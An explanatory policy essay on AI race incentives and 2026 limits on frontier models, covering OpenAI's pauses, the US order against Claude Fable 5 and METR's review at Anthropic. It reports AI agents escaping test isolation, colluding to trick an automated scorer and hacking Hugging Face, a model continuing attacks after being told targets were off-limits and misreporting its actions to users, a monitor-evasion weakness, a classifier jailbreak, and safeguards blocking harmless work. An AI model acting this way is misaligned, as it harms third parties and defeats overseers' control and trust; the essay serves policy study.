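Both companies describe a problem that game theorists would call a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose whether to hold back a risky model or go ahead. The invented numbers below show how much each outcome is worth to them, with A's payoff first.

| | B holds back | B goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
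| **A goes ahead** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too and 4 by going ahead. If B goes ahead, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by going ahead. A therefore does better by going ahead whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both go ahead and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

A rule that binds both companies removes the temptation. If it forbids going ahead, only the 3, 3 outcome remains. A large enough penalty also works. With a penalty of F, going ahead is worth 4 − F against a cautious rival and 1 − F against a careless one, while holding back is still worth 3 and 0. Holding back is better in both cases once F is greater than 1. If the regulator catches only half of violations, F must be greater than 2.

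A promise to match the other company can also work without a law. Suppose A promises to do whatever B does, and B believes it. B then gets 3 if it holds back and 1 if it doesn't, so it holds back. Anthropic's promise to match the safeguards of careful competitors has this form, but it applies only if every relevant competitor is careful, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether they are.

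The starting point also matters. If both companies begin by holding back and continue unless the other goes ahead, they stay at 3, 3. If both begin by going ahead and wait for the other to hold back, they stay at 1, 1. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic has moved from the first approach to the second for its future safeguards. It used to start with high standards and lower them if rivals did not follow, and it now starts with lower standards and raises them if rivals do. This makes the change more serious than the old exception alone would suggest.

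### Where the table goes wrong

Companies sometimes hold back alone, contrary to the table's prediction. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026. One explanation is that a developer that goes ahead faces lawsuits, lost customers and angry staff if its model causes a disaster. If it expects those losses to exceed 1 on the table's scale, they have the same effect as the penalty, and it holds back without a law.

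However, the losses have to keep up with the reward for going ahead, which Rodriguez argues will rise as AI takes over AI research. Today a company that pauses for a month falls about a month behind. If a rival's models could do all the research, the rival might make several months' progress in that time, and the gap would keep growing. A company's willingness to pause for a few weeks in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that it would accept a longer pause later.

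The table also assumes that both companies think the danger is real. A company that thinks the danger is small may prefer a race to a shared delay, and if so, a common rule makes it worse off by its own estimate. Amodei raises this point against heavy regulation, since government rules can coerce people who are sceptical of the risks and may turn out to be right. The table leaves out the public's interests too. Two companies could gain from a joint delay that saved them money while customers waited longer for useful products.

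Finally, a shared rule helps only if it covers the rivals that matter. If a law binds A but not B, A gets 0 and B gets 4, the same result as if A had made the promise alone. How much B's exemption matters depends on how far B is behind the frontier. A foreign developer two years behind gains little from a six-month delay, but one two months behind could take the lead. Anthropic proposes that outside bodies judge the safety arguments of all relevant frontier developers, and that countries harmonise their standards and spare smaller companies unnecessary burdens. Governments would have to agree on which developers are relevant and revise the list as others catch up.

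## OpenAI's pauses and release limits in 2026

OpenAI restricted its own models several times between July and October 2026. It halted some training twice, released GPT-6 Astra but withheld the model's strongest hacking abilities from most users, and cancelled the release of the next version. The first restriction followed an attack by OpenAI's models on another company.

### The Hugging Face incident

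On 16 July, Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI did not know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 19 July an internal alert led OpenAI's staff to the company's own agents, and on 21 July the company said publicly that its models were behind the attack.

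The agents were taking part in an OpenAI test of how well several models could exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. Some of the problems may have had no solution, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got past the isolation, worked together through unauthorised channels, ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. An internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release drove the attack.

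Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's request and took no payment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings for Redwood. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack. The most common reason the agents gave in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

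The investigators had good access in some respects. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and, METR (2026) notes, invited them back to its premises twice, partly to fill gaps in the data. But the two sides agreed limits on the work. The investigators did not examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, the full extent of the break-in or the fixes OpenAI planned, and they did not see OpenAI's own report before publication. Their work is strong evidence of what the agents did that week, but it does not confirm OpenAI's account of how to prevent a repeat.

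OpenAI had evidence of the problem well before the attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant these findings were, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several such signs. An evidence-triggered limit requires the evidence to reach someone with the authority to act on it, which did not happen for about six weeks.

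### The August pause

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then let each kind of work resume after checking the security. It also quarantined the weights of the model that had led the attack. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Agents had first learnt to communicate without permission during this kind of training, which rewards a model for completing tasks. OpenAI held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on 28 August. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and work on customer-facing products continued throughout.

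The attack was only one of the reasons for the pause. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. It based this conclusion on internal tests and expert assessments. The evidence behind the pause was therefore uneven. Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself and outside investigators had studied it, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's own account of the danger from Astra.

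OpenAI says the security work was very costly and delayed its research, but it hasn't given a total cost. It estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks. Experts told Fortune that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

Anthropic did not join the pause. It had recently published a 186-page report and said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed that this could put the two companies on different release schedules just as both were preparing to go public.

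### GPT-6 Astra's staged access

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. A model meets the threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the designation. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known software flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user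 account. OpenAI named no outside body that had confirmed the designation.

OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient and launched Astra in early September despite the model's Critical status, but it limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. The restriction on other users covered only this ability and only this model. OpenAI planned to admit more defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

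Even so, the safeguards inconvenienced people who had no interest in hacking. OpenAI warned that they could mistake legitimate work for misuse, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that they could slow or stop tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user might have to review a flagged action before Astra continued, while a task running through another company's software would stop.

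OpenAI and an outside tester got different results on whether Astra would stay within its instructions. OpenAI called it "our most aligned model to date". In a test modelled on the July incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Astra in simulated software projects before its release. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, Astra completed an unauthorised attack through the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, which took a smaller set of tests. Astra sometimes continued after the testers had explicitly told it that such targets were out of bounds.

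Both results can be right, because the tests measure responses to different temptations. Neither test used OpenAI's normal safeguards, and the institute cautioned that Astra may have behaved differently because it recognised that it was in a simulation. A more capable model may also finish more of the attacks it begins, so part of the increase could reflect greater skill rather than greater willingness to attack. But a regulator who had seen only OpenAI's test might have concluded that the problem was almost solved, which is a good argument for independent confirmation even when a developer reports results honestly.

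### The September pause

The stricter controls failed within weeks. On 20 September an agent that was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web during a training exercise reached the live internet and sent a series of questions to a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the automatic shutdown failed, and staff had to end the run by hand two and a half hours after the alert. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they pause the activity. If this alert was in that category, staff took five times that long to end the run.

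OpenAI stopped the affected run and decided never to resume training that model. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had fixed the gap and tested the system further. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* quotes OpenAI's explanation that its "safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The wider pause was sensible because, once that assumption had failed for one model, OpenAI could no longer rely on it for the others.

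The announcement came on 25 September, hours after another disclosure. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites. In one, agents copied freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. The commission said the agents had accessed no non-public information, and the Department of Education found no effect on its own website or databases. Transluce, an outside evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack the department's site, but OpenAI had not confirmed this.

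The pause ended on 1 October. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes the company as saying it lasted 11 days, a count that starts with the incident, not the announcement. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They found several new ways to reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they used. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, the company now trains its frontier models on stored web pages, without live internet access, and considers this the responsible approach given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security.

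OpenAI reported the restart on 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood had disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified the fixes. The decision that training was safe to resume therefore rested mainly on OpenAI's own testing.

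### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, while the pause was still in force, OpenAI also announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI's safety team had found that the model sometimes continued projects without asking for permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and inaccurately told users what it had done. It deceived users more often than its predecessor.

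Jain said the new model was less inclined to give up on difficult tasks, which customers want, but that a persistent model is also more likely to exceed its permissions. The July agents had shown the same persistence in a more extreme form.

OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's tendencies rather than its capabilities, so a law that copied only the Preparedness Framework's capability thresholds might have allowed its release. No outside body has published a test of GPT-6.1 Astra that would confirm OpenAI's finding. The British results concern the earlier Astra, and OpenAI said the 20 September incident involved a different model from either of these. Outsiders have less reason to doubt a company's evidence when the company gives up a product because of it, but they still cannot tell whether the company set the right threshold for release.

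### What the targeted limits show

OpenAI's actions are some of the best available evidence for limits on particular models. The table sets out what it restricted and why.

| Announced | What OpenAI limited | Its evidence | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run, until 28 August | The July attack; early signs of Critical cyber ability in Astra | Hugging Face, METR and Redwood for the attack; no named body for Astra |
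| 1 September | Access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities | Benchmarks and expert-led tests | No named body for the Critical rating |
| 25 September | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models, until 1 October | An agent's escape onto the internet during training | None published for this escape |
| 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests of honesty and obedience to limits | None published |

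In each case, a fairly specific finding led to a fairly specific restriction, and customers kept the products they already had. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and Luna only a week before it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. An industry-wide waiting period would also have delayed Sol and Luna and the models of companies that had no incident.

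Targeted limits can also apply inside a company. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI stopped the internal deployment of a model, then resumed it on a limited scale under new controls. OpenAI says the gradual approach let it find and close gaps before widening access, and that using a model reveals behaviour that earlier tests miss. A complete ban on internal use would have prevented OpenAI from seeing that behaviour.

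The pauses and release limits depended on OpenAI's willingness to act. It chose the tests, decided what counted as a failure and set the conditions for restarting. Its record in the second half of 2026 is better than a cynic would have predicted, but it acted after a public embarrassment and under scrutiny from Congress. A law could make the same limits compulsory and let an outside body decide when they end.

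### Harm before release

A rule about release would not have prevented the July attack or reduced the harm to Hugging Face. OpenAI never meant to release the model that led the attack, so a waiting period, staged access or an order to withdraw the model would have made no difference. This counts against a uniform waiting period as much as against a limit on one model's release. The incident shows that some rules must cover training and testing, not that every release needs a delay.

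OpenAI's own thresholds would have missed the danger too, because no model before Astra had the Critical rating that requires safeguards during development. Testing a single agent would also have understated the risk, because OpenAI found that the agents achieved far more by pooling their work than any could have alone.

The tests that evidence-triggered limits rely on can themselves cause harm. Testers often switch off some of a model's safeguards to see everything it can do, as OpenAI did in July. Independent testing carries the same risk, and OpenAI has disclosed separate incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of cyber evaluations run by outside bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute. A law that required more tests, or a second test by an independent body, would create more opportunities for a model to escape unless the law also set rules for containing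 models.

Supporters of targeted limits can reply that those rules are themselves narrow. A government could require secure testing environments, constant monitoring and a working means of shutdown without stopping training or delaying releases. OpenAI's figures suggest this would help a great deal. When OpenAI reran the July test with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack other systems fell more than a hundredfold. The company also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

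These figures probably overstate how well the monitors work, because OpenAI improved them using what it had learnt from the incident and then checked them against the same incident. METR and Redwood did not assess the claim. The September escape was a fairer test because nobody knew in advance what the agent would do. The network controls and the automatic shutdown both failed, but monitoring caught the escape in minutes. In July, more than a week had passed before an alert led staff to the agents. Containment standards would reduce the danger, but OpenAI's decision to keep training offline suggests that the company doesn't yet trust them to eliminate it.

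The remedy is narrow in what it restricts, but it would have to cover every developer of sufficiently capable models. If limits applied to each developer only after its own agents first escaped, there would be a new victim each time. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests, and OpenAI's new precautions don't protect Hugging Face from other companies' agents. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to match its own models' abilities soon.

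OpenAI has accepted part of this argument by calling for changes to SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, that would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation and to strengthen security throughout development. On the three axes, these changes would be an industry-wide restriction that applies in advance but limits only the conditions under which developers train and test. OpenAI would gain if its rivals had to pay for protections it has already built, which is a reason to examine the details but not to reject the idea.

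Small developers would fare better if the rule covered only models with advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI's monitoring requirement for training and tests with tools works this way, starting at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. But a new model has to be tested to show whether it is below such a line, and that first test may be the dangerous one. Containment could therefore be required for the first tests of any model above a compute threshold, and after that it could depend on the results. Monitoring costs would then be roughly proportional to use, although the engineering for a secure test environment would remain a fixed cost.

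Someone would also have to check compliance. METR wants outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, with enough access to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The July investigation required OpenAI's consent, and it left out the questions a regulator would need answered before setting a containment standard.

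## The US order against Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released three days earlier. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, and Fable 5 stayed offline until 1 July. The government limited one company's models because of a reported flaw, so the case shows how an evidence-triggered limit works when officials apply it. OpenAI's pauses later that summer were the company's own decision.

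### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409. The official text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives the date as 2 June, though at least one press account gives 3 June. According to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026), the order was a response to new models, particularly Anthropic's Mythos Preview, that far outpaced people at finding and exploiting software flaws.

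The order requires several agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are "covered frontier models". A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The public may wait longer than 30 days, since the trusted partners get access first.

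Participation is voluntary. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or "preclearance" for new models. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, wrote that the framework would apply only to models with a "meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities". He added that shortening the review to 30 days, from 90 in an earlier draft, would let companies comply without delaying releases.

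Agencies had until 1 August to write the framework, so it did not yet exist when Fable 5 came out. But in the weeks before launch, Anthropic had let the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers attack the model's safeguards. The dispute arose even though officials had already had an informal version of the review that the order describes.

### The bypass and the order to suspend

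Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for general use and had classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers found prompts that got past these safeguards. Fable 5 identified several software flaws for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one.

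After learning of Amazon's report, the government sent its directive at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the national security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. The directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off Americans as well. It reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council, a think tank.

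The speed of the withdrawal is a point in favour of limits that take effect after release, because it shows that a developer can switch off a model on its own servers within hours, even one with hundreds of millions of users. But export controls were poorly suited to the problem. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that Commerce most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it tell a company privately that certain exports need a licence. Commerce has regularly sent such letters to chip exporters about particular customers in China, but it had never applied one this broadly. A Harvard Law Review essay also describes the export rules as a strained fit. A Biden-era rule would have created a control category for model weights, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025.

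An export rule separates users by nationality, which was irrelevant to the reported flaw, since an American criminal could have used the same prompts. A restriction based on the evidence would have blocked certain cybersecurity requests from everyone and left the rest of the product available.

### What the evidence showed

Amazon sells access to Claude through its cloud service but does not control Anthropic, and Anthropic accepted that the bypass worked. In that sense, the flaw was independently confirmed. It is much less clear that the flaw created marginal risk by making anyone more dangerous.

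Anthropic tested this by giving the same tasks to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws described in Amazon's report. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the exploit demonstration. If these results are right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have done the same work with another model.

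Nearly 150 security specialists had signed an open letter in support of Anthropic by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised it. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that the signatories, who included executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, argued that other leading models had the same weakness and that the ban hurt defenders more than attackers. Their experience makes these claims more credible, but they also wanted the model back for their own work, and a letter is weaker evidence than a published test.

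Anthropic adds that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards before and after the company changed them and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI's support would matter a great deal because it is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order. However, this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view, and it concerns the strength of the safeguards, not whether other models could do the same work. Anthropic's comparison with other models is plausible, and an outside laboratory could easily repeat it, but no independent body has publicly confirmed it.

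The government published neither its order nor its reasons, but Anthropic's own descriptions support a reasonable case for the order. The company says Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards, so those safeguards are what keep these abilities from the public. An official who learns of one bypass may fear that a wider one will follow. Anthropic itself thinks that eventually people will probably find "universal" jailbreaks, which unlock a wide range of harmful behaviour.

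The testing before launch is more relevant to this fear than comparisons with GPT-5.5, a weaker model with fewer capabilities for a jailbreak to unlock. Outside and internal testers spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, although the public had used the model for only three days when the order arrived. Amazon's report is therefore weak evidence of immediate danger. It may have justified further testing but doesn't seem to have justified taking the whole model offline.

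Fable 5's safeguards also made such a report more likely. Anthropic had set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless so that they would catch more of the harmful ones. It says Amazon's technique unblocked only requests within this safety margin. Another developer's model might answer the same request without any bypass, and nobody would report a flaw. If officials act on every bypass without considering what the user gained from it, they give developers a reason to build narrower safeguards.

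Anthropic warned that applying the same standard to every company would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It had an obvious interest in saying so, but the warning holds if any narrow bypass is enough to trigger a limit, because no developer can yet prevent them all. Such a trigger would in effect restrict the whole industry.

### How access returned

The administration and Anthropic disagree about whether the order was avoidable. According to the Atlantic Council, an unnamed White House official told Politico that the administration had spent hours pleading with Anthropic to cooperate and used export controls only as a last resort. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding.

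In a letter on 26 June, Commerce let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Fortune (2026) reported that the letter did not change the restrictions on Fable 5. Mythos 5 came back first despite having fewer safeguards, which makes sense because officials had approved its users. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order.

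In exchange, DW reports, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government. According to the Atlantic Council, the letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also said that Anthropic would coordinate on future models and report malicious activity, and that only approved US organisations could use Mythos 5. Anthropic's own, longer list of commitments includes giving officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards for those models. It also includes notifying officials of significant jailbreaks and providing staff and computing power for joint research.

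Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Fable 5 now passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model that can find the same flaws, according to Anthropic's own tests. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. The change therefore made the product slightly worse for users and probably gave the public little extra protection.

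The fix was narrow, and Commerce could have set a deadline for it and let the model stay online. If the White House official is right, Anthropic had some chance to offer it earlier. The Atlantic Council points out that Commerce often explains its restrictions in the Federal Register but negotiated this agreement in private. As a result, the next company to receive such an order will not know which of Anthropic's concessions mattered.

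### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as a limited preview for selected partners. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI as saying that the government had requested the limited preview. Sam Altman began his announcement with "Bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Accounts differ on the government's role in choosing the partners. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says the federal government had vetted them, while OpenAI said only that it had shared their participation with the government. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared OpenAI for a broad launch.

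OpenAI said it limited the release because the government asked it to, and did not cite a dangerous test result. The preview was therefore closer to a licence than to an evidence-triggered limit. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer, so the review is "voluntary" in name only. OpenAI may have had other reasons to cooperate, but a company that had just seen a rival lose its main product would have found the request hard to refuse.

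The policy analyst Dean Ball reached a similar conclusion from the political right. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the preview, he argues that the executive order had in practice created an involuntary licensing system. He objects that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", and thinks this includes the administration, which would leave companies without a defined safety standard to meet.

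Ball and Kevin Frazier had already backed a lighter arrangement, which the James Madison Institute describes. Developers would agree to share with CAISI any model that has materially new abilities, a few weeks before its public release. The government would use the time to identify threats and coordinate a response through existing channels. This would need no new legislation. Officials would get a warning but no veto, and a warning may not be enough if the model is too dangerous to release at all.

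### Why the companies wanted common rules

After the suspension, Anthropic repeated its view that officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process, and called for strong regulation that applied equally to all frontier developers. The events of June explain why this suited Anthropic. Fable 5 was offline while GPT-5.5, which Anthropic says could do the same work, stayed on sale. Two weeks later, OpenAI lost its own planned launch. With common rules, both companies could plan their releases, and neither would gain from an unexplained order against the other.

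A common process would also have produced better evidence. Officials could have tried Amazon's prompts on every comparable model, then restricted either every model that gave dangerous help or none. OpenAI later sought common rules too when it requested compulsory monitoring under California law.

Common rules can still favour the companies that help to write them. Anthropic is drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and has invited other developers to join. The scale has four criteria:

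- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort an attacker needs to use it;
- how easily other people can find it.

Anthropic's tests imply that Amazon's technique would score low on the first criterion. It might score high on effort, since Anthropic described it as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. A regulator would have to decide how much each score counts. The companies selling the products should not make that decision alone, because it could determine which products stay on sale.

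### The framework due on 1 August

A White House official said the administration's AI framework was "complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), which also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. A second Axios report, *Scoop* (2026), found that officials showed the final version to industry representatives in early August but did not let them scan or photograph it. The administration had still not released the framework as of 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

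Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended the meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks but defines neither term clearly. It exempts open-weight models, but officials told companies they were considering including them, according to Mitchell's *SCOOP* (2026). During the 30-day review, a developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who used it and limit its own employees' access.

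These conditions would restrict internal deployment as well as release, which few other measures do. But officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release, when developers have already finished much of the training and testing. OpenAI's models caused damage during those stages in July. The final version also had no process for companies to report publicly on incidents that models cause before release.

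Many companies with less advanced systems will probably fall outside the framework. They avoid the cost of a review but still cannot tell how close their next model is to the NSA's threshold. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) similarly objects that academic researchers and journalists cannot check whether the NSA applies its threshold consistently. Nolan (2026) reports that critics worry the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

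The NSA could describe the abilities that make a model "covered" without releasing the tasks it uses to measure them, just as a university can publish its syllabus and pass mark while keeping the exam questions secret. There is good reason to keep the tasks secret. Hickok acknowledges that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Secrecy also keeps developers from training models on the answers.

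Even a perfect benchmark of this kind would not have settled the dispute over Fable 5, because the NSA's test measures only what a model can do. Everyone already knew Fable 5 was capable, and Commerce was worried about how well its safeguards restrained it. A release limit that addresses this concern needs a separate test of the safeguards and a stated level of failure that triggers the limit.

### What a fair trigger needs

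The difficulties in June suggest five requirements for any government restriction on a particular model. Neither the suspension nor the review framework meets most of them.

| Requirement | Order against Fable 5 | EO 14409 and its framework |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None | The benchmark is classified and the framework is private |
| Named decision-maker | Reportedly the commerce secretary, but the order is secret | The NSA director decides which models are covered; various officials conduct the review |
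| Disclosed evidence | Verbal, according to Anthropic | Agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| Time limit | None made public; the controls lasted 18 days | Up to 30 days |
| Appeal | No public procedure; Anthropic negotiated | The order creates no right that a company can enforce |

The Atlantic Council's analysis proposes specific reforms to meet several of these requirements. Commerce would publish which abilities trigger a review, how severe a problem must be to count as an emergency rather than a fixable bug, what notice a company receives and how it can appeal. Congress would then put the criteria into law. CAISI would review models for safety, and Commerce's export-control bureau could restrict a model only after a written finding from CAISI. This would separate the people who judge the evidence from those who enforce the order, though both would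 still work in the same department. CAISI would also need more money, and at the time of the analysis it had no confirmed director.

The analysis proposes that emergency orders require a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm", sent to the relevant committees of Congress within 48 hours. An order would expire after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence. The required finding would probably have prevented the Fable 5 order as issued, since nobody has publicly identified any harm. But the standard may be too strict. If officials had strong evidence that a model could disable a power grid, they should not have to wait for someone to use it that way. A better standard would also allow an order when tests show that a model poses a serious danger beyond that of other available models.

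The 30-day limit would not have shortened the Fable 5 controls, which ended well before then. A first order could last only a few days. Anthropic had compared Fable 5 with other public models by the evening it received the directive, so an official laboratory could probably have run a basic check within a week. Commerce could then renew the order if the results supported it. The company and an independent tester should see the full evidence immediately. The public should get a summary without the prompts, because publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers.

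Companies may also stop reporting flaws if each report can lead to a shutdown. For this reason, the Atlantic Council does not want review thresholds to depend on information that firms volunteer. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 bypass in a partner's product, and the next team to find one may hesitate to report it.

An appeal matters partly because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, and the two sides were in court over it. Just Security notes that this led some people to speculate that the government was singling Anthropic out, though there is no public proof that it was. A judge who could see the evidence and ask why GPT-5.5 stayed on sale could have found out whether it was.

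## METR's assessment inside Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR, one of the two organisations that had investigated the Hugging Face attack, published a study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. In June, outsiders could not examine the evidence behind the order against Fable 5. For this study, METR spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, which shows the time and access that independent confirmation takes.

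### What METR saw and measured

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, an issue of Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, quotes much of the resulting report. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, and data on staff numbers, code and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff on agreed topics, which excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases Anthropic refused to provide relevant information.

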